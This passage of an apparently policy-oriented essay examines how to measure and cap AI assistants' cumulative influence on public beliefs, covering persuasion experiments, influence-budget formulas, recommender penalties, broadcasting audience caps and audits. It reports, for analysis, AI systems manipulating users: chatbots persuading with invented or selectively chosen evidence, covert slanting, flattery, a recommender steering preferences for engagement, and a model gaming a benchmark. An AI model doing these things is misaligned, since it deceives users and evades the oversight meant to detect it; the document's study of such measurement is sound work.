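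It would be fairer to tell people what happened before asking them. Costello and colleagues came close to this because they had to undo the harm. They told everyone in that group that the chatbot might have misled them, and a second AI conversation then rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, so on average people didn't keep the change once they knew about it. But belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The second conversation was also an AI arguing for a conclusion, so the experiment can't separate its persuasive effect from what people would have decided on reflection.

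Slow influence is harder to classify because it can change the values people use to judge it. Suppose five years with an assistant make someone care less about equality and more about personal responsibility. They may sincerely approve of the change afterwards, judging by values the assistant helped to form, even if they would have sincerely objected beforehand. A cautious rule would count the change as welcome only if they would approve both before and after, but this would rule out many changes that people are later glad of, such as losing a prejudice they used to defend.

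A change in belief can also be too small for people to notice in themselves, so they can't reflect on it. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, for example, the covert chatbot shifted opinion by only 0.034 SD. People can still judge a general practice, such as an assistant bringing up a basic income whenever money comes up, and say whether they would accept it. The endorsement test may therefore work better on a provider's instructions than on the resulting beliefs.

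### Whether the process resembles a fair one

A deliberative poll estimates what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts, and answer the survey again.

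In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use the opinion changes in such polls as a standard for AI influence. They reason that people who disagree about what the public should think of a tax may still agree that these polls are a legitimate way for public opinion to change.

The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four US deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, with a total of 2,460 participants. Half of the 12 topics concerned US policy, such as taxes, energy and voting rules, and the other half concerned how chatbots should behave. One proposal was a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, for about ten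 minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after these conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively correlated, both on US policy (*p* = 0.02) and on the chatbot questions (*p* = 0.01). People who talked about travel showed no such association, so discussing the topic seems to matter, and just chatting with an AI or answering the survey twice doesn't explain the result.

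In the polls on US policy, the spread of opinion narrowed, with the standard deviation of answers on a 0–10 scale falling by 0.13. After the AI conversations it rose, by 0.11 on US policy and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed (+0.03) after the conversations. The rise in spread wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it, but there is no sign that they brought people together as the polls did. Hewitt and colleagues suggest flattery as one possible reason, since a chatbot may be more likely than a political opponent to tell users what they want to hear, but they didn't test this.

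They also found no significant differences between the six models after correcting for the number of tests. Before the correction, one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, had shown a difference at *p* = 0.01. But 12 tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the simplest correction requires *p* to be below about 0.004.

Hewitt and colleagues call the models' effects strikingly similar, which I'd read cautiously.

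Each model had only about 43 people on each topic. By the 16/*d*² rule, that is enough to detect a difference between two models of about 0.6 SD on one question, or about 0.3 SD if earlier answers explain as much of the variation in later ones as they did in the eight-week experiment. Two models could therefore differ by several times the effect of the covert chatbot without this study detecting it. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, but this had no visible bearing on how much it changed their views.

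### The right direction for the wrong reasons

An assistant can also slant opinion without lowering the correlation. Suppose deliberation moves opinion on four proposals by +0.6, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.3 points, and an assistant moves it by +1.1, +0.7, +0.4 and +0.2. The assistant has added half a point to every shift and moved opinion in the opposite direction from deliberation on the last two proposals, yet the correlation is 1. It would still be 1 if the assistant's shifts were tripled. Measurers should therefore also compare the size and direction of the shifts.

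Even if chatbot users' opinions shifted exactly as much as deliberators' did, their reasoning could differ. Deliberators might turn against a cash grant after an expert explains what it would cost, and chatbot users might turn against it by the same amount after reading an invented story about fraud. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move users in the right direction by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. Their benchmark is meant to judge the process that changes people's views, but it measures only the views they end up with.

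*Just the Facts* (2026) removed features of the conspiracy conversations one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The effect disappeared only when the AI was told to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. This is reassuring about debunking because it suggests that people were responding to evidence. But a chatbot can present invented evidence in the same way, and the one that argued for conspiracy theories did so.

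Hewitt and colleagues warn against using the benchmark as a training target, because a model trained to match the polls could learn which way deliberators had moved on each proposal and push users there with whatever arguments worked best. It would score very well while doing what the benchmark is meant to detect. The polls are also an imperfect standard. Experts choose the briefing materials, another random sample of citizens might have moved differently, and the results go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A model may also sometimes have information the deliberators lacked, and it would be wrong to penalize it for that.

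They recommend treating a zero or negative correlation as a reason to investigate, alongside tests of factual belief and of fairness to different viewpoints. They also plan to screen new models with simulated users and call in people only when something looks unusual. This screening will need careful validation because simulated people converge much more readily than real ones.

### Values, selective truth and sameness

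Opinions on whether a country should have a basic income can't be scored as correct or incorrect, but facts still influence them. In the UK experiment, researching the topics moved participants toward progressive positions, about equally with chatbots and search engines. A progressive might say that this is what happens when people learn the facts, while a conservative might say that both tools draw on slanted sources. The experiment can't show who is right. Giving a third group the same facts on a plain sheet would help, because any further movement among chatbot users would have to come from the conversation, though people would still disagree about which facts to include.

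True statements can also mislead. When GPT-4o had to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, it still raised belief in them by 4.6 points, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. It did so partly by picking suggestive facts and omitting their context. Measuring what people believe afterwards catches this kind of misleading influence, which checking each sentence would miss, at least when the belief is about a fact.

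That check isn't available on a value question. Suppose three of five basic income trials found a fall in employment and two found none, and an assistant mentions only those two. One remedy is to show a random half of its users the other three trials and see whether their support for a basic income changes. If it does, their view depended on the omission. Whoever runs this test has to know what the assistant left out, and no answer can include everything.

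Accurate answers can cause trouble when everyone gets the same ones. For any group of numerical estimates,

(error of the group's average)² = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

Suppose people's estimates of some quantity are typically off by 10 points, but their errors mostly cancel, so the group's average is off by only 1. The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of individuals minus the variance of their estimates, which here gives 1 = 100 − 99. If everyone then adopts an assistant's answer that is 2 points too high, the equation becomes 4 = 4 − 0. The typical individual error falls from 10 points to 2, but the error of the group's average doubles from 1 to 2. A test of individual accuracy would show a large improvement and miss the group's loss.

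How much this matters depends on what the estimates are for. A patient choosing a dose needs their own estimate to be right. A vote, a market or a scientific field relies more on the average estimate being right, and on some people pursuing ideas that most consider wrong.

### Who decides

Any of these tests gives power to whoever applies it. If learning the truth doesn't count against a limit, someone has to decide what is true. Costello and colleagues used another AI system to check the claims in their conversations. This is practical for tens of thousands of claims, but it would be odd to base a rule about AI's influence on an AI's judgments. Governments have already intervened, with a US executive order against "woke AI" and EU rules against manipulative systems, and they have their own interest in what voters believe.

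A provider is poorly placed to judge whether its own influence is welcome, because it can describe almost any shift in belief as education and may benefit from some of those shifts. Hewitt and colleagues single out departures from the polls that materially benefit the company as especially concerning. Dividing the judgment among several groups would help. Independent researchers could judge factual accuracy, users could say which practices they accept, and citizens' assemblies could handle questions of value. None of these groups is neutral, but a provider would find it harder to capture all of them than one. They should also publish their criteria before anyone sees the results, for the same reason that applies to baselines.

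### The case for limiting even benign influence

The main reason to limit influence that passes the tests is that the tests are imperfect. When one source has most of the influence, its undetected mistakes reach nearly everyone. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and everybody follows it. A majority is then wrong on 5% of questions. If people instead divide equally among five equally accurate sources whose mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong on only about 0.1%. Each person is wrong as often as before, but on about 23% of questions at least one source disagrees with the others, which gives people a reason to check. The mistakes of chatbots trained on similar data would be far from independent, so having several of them would provide only part of this protection.

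Benign influence also builds trust that someone can exploit later. In the experiment with the unguarded GPT-4o, trust in AI rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale even among people whose chatbot had argued against a conspiracy theory. If a chatbot has given good answers for years, one edit to its system prompt, like the one at xAI, reaches people who have learned to believe it. A limit that exempted all benign influence would not address this risk until after the edit.

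The main objection to capping an assistant's cumulative influence is that a cap would harm people. During an epidemic, an assistant that held back accurate advice because it had already changed too many minds would leave people in danger, and some of them would turn to worse sources. This objection seems decisive for well-established facts with urgent consequences. It is much weaker for contested values, where nobody is harmed if the assistant sets out the main arguments, links to people who hold each view, and leaves the persuading to them.

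## Setting an influence budget

A limit on influence needs a unit, an amount and a period, even if it exempts urgent facts. Kanwal and Tran propose a formula that helps define the unit but doesn't specify the amount or period. The formula is one of five constraints they would place on an AI system that tries to improve a person's well-being. They call these constraints meta-preferences, a term that Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) use in *Recognising the importance of preference change* for people's preferences about their own preferences.

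### The Bounded Influence constraint

The constraint compares two policies, where a policy is a system's rule for choosing what to do. One is the policy under review and the other is a baseline. Someone's preferences could develop in many ways under either policy, so the formula takes the average, or expected, preferences under each. The divergence at step *t* is the distance *d* between them:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(expected preferences under the policy, expected preferences under the baseline)

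The policy then has to meet two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* for every *t*

*B* is the influence budget for the whole period, and *δ* is the ceiling on each step. If a person's preferences are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02 SD from the baseline in three successive weeks, the system has used 0.06 SD of its budget and exceeded a ceiling of 0.02 SD in the second week.

Kanwal and Tran also do not specify how to measure distance, because that depends on how the measurer represents preferences. If preferences are a list of numbers, the measure could be ordinary geometric distance. If they are probabilities of choosing each option, it could be a distance between probability distributions. For an educational product, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline.

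The ceiling limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any step, although it is described as a limit on the speed of change. With a ceiling of 0.1 SD, a system could move someone 0.1 SD from the baseline in the first week and then to 0.1 SD on the other side in the second, a change of 0.2 SD. A true speed limit would cap the difference between one step and the next. A ceiling limits how much the system can affect a vote on any given date, while a speed limit gives people time to notice the change.

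### From one person's preferences to a population's beliefs

The constraint covers one person's preferences. To apply it to a population's beliefs, the measurer has to replace preferences with answers to specified survey questions and decide how to combine them across people. The order matters because averaging everyone's answers before taking the distance lets opposite shifts cancel. An assistant that pushes half its users one way and half equally far the opposite way would then use none of its budget.

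In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, averaging over everyone before taking the distance gives the net shift of roughly 0.006 SD. Taking the distance separately for supporters and opponents of a basic income, then averaging the two distances weighted by group size, gives 0.034 SD, almost six times as much for the same conversations. Since nobody can observe individual shifts, distances within groups chosen in advance are probably the best available compromise.

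Adding up individual budgets also leaves out what people pass on to one another. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that with many users the problem becomes controlling linked trajectories, with indirect effects that individual limits don't capture. A population budget therefore has to include non-users.

The formula can also miss the influence of a product's design. Kanwal and Tran distinguish a system's actions from the way designers structure the interaction, such as how they frame options. If the policy under review and the baseline both run in an app whose home page suggests talking about the economy, the effect of those suggestions cancels out in the comparison.

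A companion rule, Epistemic Integrity, requires that the expected error in each factual belief that shapes a person's preferences not grow from one step to the next. The rule does not cover moral disagreement, and the proposal advises caution where reliable evidence is scarce.

The two rules can conflict. An assistant that corrects a user's mistake about an employment trial satisfies Epistemic Integrity, but if the user's support for a basic income then changes, the correction counts against the influence budget. Choosing a balanced model as the baseline removes most of this conflict, because the user would have learned the same result from that model.

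Epistemic Integrity should also compare people's errors with what they would have been under the baseline, rather than with their errors at the previous step. Otherwise, an assistant could break the rule without answering any questions, because when a new trial overturns an old one, everyone who hasn't heard about it becomes more mistaken. For a population, the rule should apply within groups as well as on average, since an assistant could reduce the average error by correcting most people while misleading a minority.

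### What a shift costs

The budget is measured in SD-weeks because the steps are weekly and beliefs are measured in SD. A shift of 0.01 SD that lasts all year uses 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 SD-weeks. A shift of 0.10 SD that lasts five weeks and then disappears uses nearly the same amount, 0.50 SD-weeks, but would have ten times the effect on a referendum held during those five weeks. The ceiling is meant to limit such peaks. A regulator could also give the weeks before a vote extra weight in the sum.

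The comparison changes over a longer period. After five years, the lasting shift totals 2.6 SD-weeks, while the brief one still totals only 0.50. Most shifts fade gradually. A shift that starts at 0.10 SD and halves about every four weeks totals 0.64 SD-weeks.

If the budget resets each calendar year, a provider can use two years' budgets back to back. With a budget of 0.52 SD-weeks and a ceiling of 0.02 SD, it could hold a shift at the ceiling from July to December, using up that year's budget, and continue until June on the next year's. The total over those 52 weeks would be 1.04 SD-weeks, twice the annual budget. Applying the limit to *any* 52 consecutive weeks prevents this.

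### A sample budget

Kanwal and Tran don't say how large *B* should be. One way to choose it is to work backwards from a consequence. If beliefs about a yes-or-no question follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split, a shift of 0.01 SD moves about 0.4% of people from one answer to the other. In the invented country, that is 400,000 adults. That percentage is also about the low end of DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate of Fox News's effect on the Republican vote share in 2000. A regulator willing to tolerate an average shift of 0.01 SD, and twice that at any one time, would set a budget of 0.52 SD-weeks in any 52 weeks and a ceiling of 0.02 SD.

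The next table applies this budget to the assistant that tilts toward a basic income, assuming the shift stays constant all year. The last two rows use the network model, where *L* is the weight people place on social input.

| Method of counting | Shift across all adults (SD) | Cost over a year (SD-weeks) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a balanced model, direct shift only | 0.0016 | 0.08 | Complies |
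| Against the previous version, direct shift only | 0.0136 | 0.71 | Breaks the budget |
| The same, with spread to non-users, *L* = 0.5 | 0.027 | 1.4 | Breaks both limits |
| The same, with spread to non-users, *L* = 0.9 | 0.136 | 7.1 | Breaks both limits |

These figures assume that the regulator knows the shift exactly. The confidence interval from the eight-week experiment, converted to the whole country over a year, runs from zero to 1.44 SD-weeks, so the assistant might have had no influence or used almost three times its budget.

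To meet the budget, the direct shift among users must stay below 0.025 SD. Distinguishing a shift of 0.034 SD from one of 0.025 SD takes about 41,000 people in each group, even with earlier answers as informative as those Velez and colleagues had. Surveying new people every week would also help, because independent errors partly cancel over the year, but it would cost 52 times as much as a single survey.

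Since the measurement will rarely be that precise, the rule has to assign the burden of proof. Requiring a regulator to prove a breach would reward providers for measuring badly. If providers must prove compliance instead, even a harmless assistant can fail. In a study the size of the eight-week experiment, a measured shift of zero would still have an interval reaching 0.73 SD-weeks, well over the budget. But providers would then have a reason to pay for larger studies, though small ones may not be able to afford them.

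Noise also inflates the measured influence, because a distance can't be negative and so chance differences between the groups count as influence whichever way they point. In a study of that size, they would add about 0.30 SD-weeks a year on average if the assistant had no effect. Dividing users into ten equal subgroups, to stop opposite shifts from cancelling, raises this to about 0.94. The measurer can estimate the noise and subtract it, but the subtraction has its own uncertainty.

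### Penalized recommender systems

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried a related idea on recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, they simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. Some tastes made users more predictable and therefore easier to keep engaged, so a recommender could increase engagement by steering users toward those tastes.

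The method starts by training a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can predict how their preferences would develop under a recommender not yet deployed. The designers then train a new recommender on the sum of three scores. The first, engagement, measures how well the chosen items suit the user's preferences at that moment. The other two measure how well the same items would have suited the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. The random recommender stands in for having no recommender, and Carroll and colleagues call the changes under it "natural preference shifts".

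A recommender trained only for long-term engagement drove users' preferences into one small region. Adding the two extra scores to the training objective kept users much closer to their initial and natural preferences. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, while the combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Part of that rise is expected, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize the combined score. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which would probably matter to a company that sells advertising.

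Those results came from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users and scored with the users' true preferences. A real company would have only the learned model's estimates. These estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly but put the unpenalized one's combined score at 8.91 instead of 6.33. A correct ranking is enough to choose the better of two systems, but enforcing a cap also requires accurate scores. If a rule required a combined score of at least 8, the unpenalized recommender would have passed based on its estimated score, even though its true score was too low.

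Unlike a cap, a penalty discourages influence without limiting it, so a system with enough to gain will accept the penalty. But a small measurement error changes a penalty only slightly, whereas near a cap the same error can change whether the system is judged to be over the limit.

It isn't clear how well any of this would carry over to chatbots. Carroll and colleagues designed their setting so that the recommender would benefit from manipulating people, and they warn that real users' preferences change in more complicated ways. A chatbot also needs a different baseline, because random answers to questions would be useless, while random recommendations are at least watchable.

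### When avoiding influence means doing nothing

A budget of zero looks like the safest choice. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined something close to it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They modified a standard model of decision-making, in which an agent takes actions and collects rewards, so that the agent's actions can alter the person whose preferences determine the rewards.

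In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, even if he would come to like them. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would always want to see them. Suppose the system tries to satisfy whatever preferences Bob has at each moment. The system loses 100 points for the first exposure and gains 100 for each later one, so over three or more steps its best policy is to convert him.

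Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such a system and found that each one either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One objective requires the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system, which is roughly Bounded Influence with *B* = 0. In most of their examples, the only policy it recommended was to do nothing.

Another objective, which they propose themselves, permits influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would consider the result at least as good as inaction. This rules out converting Bob, but it can also rule out almost everything else. Suppose reading about an employment trial could turn a user into either a supporter or an opponent of a basic income, and these two versions of the user would disagree about whether the assistant should have mentioned it. The assistant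 must then keep quiet about the trial, even though the user asked.

A budget above zero avoids this paralysis by allowing some contestable influence without requiring anyone to prove that it is good. But it doesn't determine how a system uses the allowance. If the provider trains its assistant to maximize subscriptions, the assistant may use the whole allowance to promote the beliefs that sell the most subscriptions.

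### Capping beliefs, exposure or audience share

A regulator that can't measure belief change precisely enough could cap something easier to count. The limits in this table are invented.

| What the cap limits | Example limit | Result for the invented assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief change | 0.52 SD-weeks a year | Depends on the baseline | Needs very large surveys |
| Exposure | 1 million slanted conversations a week | Probably over, at about 1.4 million | Ignores how persuasive each conversation is |
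| Audience share | 30% of adults | Over, at 40% | Ignores whether there is a slant |

The exposure cap is easier to check than the belief cap, but counting errors could leave the true number of slanted conversations well above or below the limit. It also counts a passing remark the same as a long argument, although the overt conversations in the eight-week experiment had about five times the effect of the covert arguments. A provider could halve its number of slanted conversations, make each one five times as effective, and end up with more influence.

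An audience cap would restrict a perfectly balanced assistant used by 40% of adults but not a heavily slanted one used by 29%. Its advantage is that it applies before anything goes wrong, so if somebody edits a system prompt overnight, the cap has already limited how many people the edit can reach.

Broadcasting law offers precedents for the audience cap. For more than twenty years, the United States barred any company from owning television stations that together reached over 39% of households. The FCC (2026), which regulates broadcasting, repealed that rule on August 6 and will now review each deal separately. It argued that streaming services already reach more than 80% of US adults and that digital platforms face no limit on their national reach. A cap on chatbots that exempted the AI summaries in search results would invite the same objection.

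The repeal may not survive. Gomez (2026) argued in her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, that Congress had put the 39% limit into law and only Congress could change it. The majority replied that Congress had never taken away the agency's power to change it. In late November, unions and nonprofit groups asked a federal appeals court in San Francisco to suspend the repeal while their challenge proceeds (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). A second appeals court, in Washington, has received similar challenges (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*).

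Even before the cap's repeal, FCC staff had waived it for the broadcaster Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of its rival Tegna, according to Washington Examiner's *FCC removes TV broadcasters' market share cap* (2026). The deal is now held up in court. An FCC commissioner said in an April statement that the merged company would reach more than 80% of households. Whoever sets a numerical limit on influence should therefore also decide who may grant exceptions to it.

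The American rule counted the households that a company's stations could reach, whether or not anyone was watching. By that measure, a new chatbot reaches everyone with an internet connection the day it launches.

Germany limits television companies' influence based on actual viewing. Its Interstate Media Treaty (Gesetze Bayern, *MStV*) lets a company run any number of national television channels unless this gives it dominant power over opinion. The law presumes such power when the company's channels average 30% of the audience over a year, or 25% in some cases, such as when the company also dominates a related media market. A presumption suits an uncertain measurement better than an automatic ban does, because regulators can investigate further before deciding whether a company that crosses the threshold has too much power.

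The German rule is also under revision. In October 2025, the federal states' broadcasting commission, the Rundfunkkommission (2025), agreed that a reformed law should cover companies with substantial influence over whether people can reach and find content. The states intend the new treaty to regulate AI-based information systems, according to taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026). Menschen Machen Medien's *Marktmacht von Big Tech begrenzen* (2026) reports that the draft could force companies such as Google and Meta to separate parts of their business. According to Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026), the plans were still at the consultation stage in November, and one would reduce the commission that now monitors media concentration to an advisory role.

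Applying a share limit to chatbots requires choosing what the share is measured against. If one assistant handles 60% of all chatbot conversations about news, but chatbots supply only 5% of the news people consume, the assistant's share is 60% of chatbot news but 3% of all news. Share limits can also be easier to enforce in broadcasting, where regulators can act when a company seeks a licence. The American rule told the FCC not to grant or transfer a licence that would take a company over the limit. An assistant can grow through downloads, without a licence or merger, so enforcing a cap could mean turning users away.

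### Why privacy budgets add up

Limits called budgets are most developed in data privacy, where the privacy losses from separate releases provably add up. To satisfy differential privacy, a definition computer scientists introduced in 2006, a statistics office adds random noise to what it publishes. A release has a privacy loss of at most *ε* if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by no more than a factor of *e*^*ε*.

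For two releases with independent noise, the factors multiply:

*e*^*ε*₁ × *e*^*ε*₂ = *e*^(*ε*₁ + *ε*₂)

Two releases with privacy losses of *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ have a combined privacy loss of at most *ε*₁ + *ε*₂. Ten releases with a loss of 0.1 each therefore have a combined loss of at most 1. This limit holds even if the office chooses the second question after seeing the first answer, and regardless of what else an attacker knows.

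There is no comparable theorem for influence. Privacy loss depends on how the office adds noise, so the office can calculate it before publishing anything. The effect of a chatbot's answer depends on the reader, and measuring answers separately doesn't tell us the most they could do together. Suppose one answer persuades people that official statistics are unreliable, but this alone doesn't change their view of a basic income. Another dismisses the official employment trial, but convinces nobody who still trusts the statistics. Measured separately, neither answer changes support for a basic income, but together they could have a large effect.

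The distance formula does give a weaker guarantee. The shift from two answers together can't exceed the shift from the first plus the further shift from the second among people who have already received the first. A provider can therefore add up the effects of successive updates to get an upper bound on the total, provided that it tests each update on top of the earlier ones and the effects don't change over time. Adding up laboratory results for individual conversations doesn't give an upper bound.

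The two kinds of budget also differ in how they account for time. An office can't take back a published statistic, so its privacy losses only accumulate. Beliefs can drift back, which is why an influence budget needs to be measured in SD-weeks. The mathematics doesn't determine where to set the limit in either case, and choosing *ε* is as much a policy judgment as choosing *B*.

### Dividing the budget

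A single budget for all topics would let a provider concentrate its influence on one of them. Separate budgets for each topic would prevent this, but a provider could still shift opinion slightly on every topic at once. Suppose it moves opinion on 20 political questions by 0.01 SD each, all in the same political direction. If answers to any two questions correlate at 0.2, people's average position across the 20 moves by about 0.02 SD, twice the shift on any single question. The regulator would therefore need to limit the shift in the average position too. The regulator should also draw up the list of topics itself, since a provider that could divide "basic income" into payments, funding and eligibility would triple its allowance.

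A small average shift can also include a large shift in one group. An average shift of 0.01 SD across 100 million adults could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a million people in a few closely contested districts moved by a full SD. Separate limits for each group would prevent the second case, but checking them requires large samples. Detecting a shift of 0.02 SD in one group takes about 8,200 people with the assistant and 8,200 without it, even when people's earlier answers predict their later ones well. Checking 50 groups would take more than 800,000 people.

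Limits based on the whole population are also far too loose for small providers. A company with 400,000 users in the invented country could shift their beliefs by 2.5 SD, an enormous change, while moving the national average by only 0.01 SD. Kanwal and Tran suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence, which would spare small companies some of the expense. But a small provider would still need a limit on the average shift among its own users.

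If each of six large providers has its own national allowance of 0.01 SD, and all six lean the same way, the total could reach 0.06 SD. Dividing one national budget in proportion to users avoids this and allows every provider the same shift per user. However, it gives the largest total allowance to whichever provider is already the largest. Letting providers buy and sell allowances, as factories do with pollution permits, would be worse. Who emits a tonne of carbon dioxide makes no difference to the damage it does, but the providers that most wanted to change the public's mind would buy the most influence.

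Separate allowances would also reward a company for launching a second chatbot under another name. Broadcasting rules address this problem by grouping outlets by owner. The FCC's old rule counted all parties under common control as one owner, and the German treaty adds up the audiences of every channel attributable to the same company. But a budget based on ownership alone would still give separate allowances to two chatbots that have different owners but run on the same underlying model and share its slant.

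## Enforcing and auditing a limit

An influence budget does nothing unless the provider acts when its measured influence gets close to the limit and someone outside the company can check that it did. The provider can reduce its influence in several ways, which differ in how fast they work and in what users lose.

### What a provider can change

The mildest measure is to change how the assistant answers a disputed question when the user hasn't asked for one side. For example, it would set out the main arguments for and against a basic income instead of favoring it. Small changes to instructions can have large effects. Adding one sentence had a large effect on GPT-4o's conspiracy arguments, as did deleting one guideline on Grok's explanations of abortion posts, though the Grok test covered only the text of the explanations.

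Users would get longer answers and fewer recommendations, which is a loss to a voter facing a list of unfamiliar judges. A provider can also make answers too vague. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". But the provider doesn't need to refuse one-sided requests. If a user asked for a speech in favour of a basic income, a balanced model would write it too, so the speech adds nothing to influence measured against that baseline.

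The provider could also vary its sources and framings so that users don't all receive the same slant. If the assistant picks one of ten sets of sources at random for each user, the sets' leans largely cancel in the average, as they do among independent advisers. If each set leans by about 0.1 units, the average lean would be about 0.03 units. But the gross shift doesn't fall, because every user still gets a slanted set. Two users who ask the same question would also get different answers, and one might get the weaker sources. The support for this measure is theoretical. For example, Acemoglu and colleagues found that separate specialized AIs can serve a population better than a single one.

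Retraining a model to reduce a measured slant can correct leanings that did not come from its instructions, but the correction is limited by the precision of the measurement. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues estimated a shift of 0.034 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.069 SD. If a provider trained away exactly 0.034 SD, the remaining shift could be anywhere from 0.035 SD in the original direction to 0.034 SD in the opposite one. Retraining can also change unrelated behaviour that users valued.

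Some evidence suggests that training can move a model toward a written standard. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company's newer models comply better with its published rules, although part of the improvement comes from judging old models by recent rules. OpenAI also warns that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. For example, a model trained to sound balanced about a basic income might still favor one side when a user asks about job losses.

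Restricting who may change system instructions has almost no downside for users, apart from a delay when an urgent correction needs a second person's approval. The Grok episode of May 2025 is the best argument for the restriction, but promising to review prompt changes isn't enough. xAI made that promise after the episode, and two months later it had to remove another directive that the review had either failed to stop or never covered.

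Rolling back a release is the fastest way to undo a bad update. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. People could see the flattery, which isn't true of a small slant in a model's answers. A rollback also removes whatever the new version did better.

The provider has to roll back an update before the budget runs out, because beliefs don't return to the baseline at once. The hypothetical assistant, measured against its previous version, uses 0.0136 SD-weeks of its budget each week and would exhaust the 0.52 SD-weeks after 38 weeks. If the shift halves every four weeks after the rollback, it uses another 0.07 SD-weeks as it fades, so the provider has to act by about week 33.

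Before rolling back, it should also check how far the old version is from the balanced model. The updated assistant was 0.004 SD from the balanced model, and the update had moved users by 0.034 SD, so the old version was 0.030 SD from the balanced model in the opposite direction. Rolling back would satisfy a limit defined against the previous version but make the slant more than seven times as large.

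### What the companies have promised

Anthropic and OpenAI both address influence through rules of conduct, which apply to each reply. Every reply can follow these rules while the total influence keeps growing, and a measured limit applies to that total.

Anthropic writes that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them toward its own views "could have an outsized effect on society". It asks Claude to prefer approaches that help people weigh evidence, and to avoid encouraging excessive dependence on AI or "a homogenization of views". Claude may still share opinions and call a claim false. Anthropic also counts selective emphasis and misleading but technically true statements as deception, so this standard would cover an assistant that mentions only two of five employment trials.

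Claude can't track its cumulative influence from inside one conversation. Anthropic gives a similar reason for providing Claude with more specific guidelines, which is that the company sees patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal. This is a good reason for the provider, rather than the model, to enforce a cumulative limit. However, outsiders can't read everything that shapes Claude's answers, because Anthropic may use some of these guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely. Anthropic also says on the constitution's web page that Claude's behaviour may depart from the text, that it will be open about where this happens, and that some specialized models don't fully fit the document.

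In OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), the company commits not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026, but Mowshowitz compared the two in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found these top-level commitments unchanged. The company has also pledged never to use ChatGPT's system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. Because this pledge covers only intentional acts, an unplanned bias in the model doesn't break it, even if that bias shifts the beliefs of 40 million people.

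In OpenAI's Model Spec, objectivity is a default that users and outside developers can switch off by asking explicitly. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version keeps this default and adds that the model shouldn't infer that people want a particular perspective from what it thinks they want to hear. Models that follow this rule would avoid one common kind of personalized slant. But a developer can still build a slanted news app on OpenAI's model, because OpenAI encourages developers to follow its commitments on transparency and objectivity but doesn't require it.

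OpenAI also has a principle about controlling side effects, which resembles impact regularization. Mowshowitz reports that the October version lowered it from a rule nobody could override to one that users can. He regrets the change, though according to an AI system he consulted, it made no practical difference given what users could already do. Letting users override the rule is a problem for limiting influence because they can consent only to side effects on their own beliefs.

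Some of these promises are easier to test than others:

| Promise | Company | How an outsider could test it |
|---|---|---|
| No system messages that intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Read the messages, though the text may not reveal the intent |
| Objective answers unless someone asks otherwise | OpenAI | Send paired prompts from accounts with different political histories |
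| No hidden agenda | Anthropic | Compare Claude's instructions with its answers |
| No push toward more similar views | Anthropic | Compare the spread of opinion in two randomly assigned groups |

Anthropic could turn the last promise into a measured limit by adding a number. For example, it could require that the spread of opinion among Claude's users fall no more than 0.02 SD below that of a holdout group. Detecting a difference that small would take about 20,000 people in each group.

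### Asking the same questions over time

The simplest audit for an outsider is to send a chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes in the answers. This needs no permission and can catch an edited system prompt within days. An auditor who tracks 100 questions for a year makes 5,200 weekly comparisons, and at the usual 5% significance level about 260 will show a change by chance alone. Repeating each flagged test with fresh replies would cut the false alarms to about 13.

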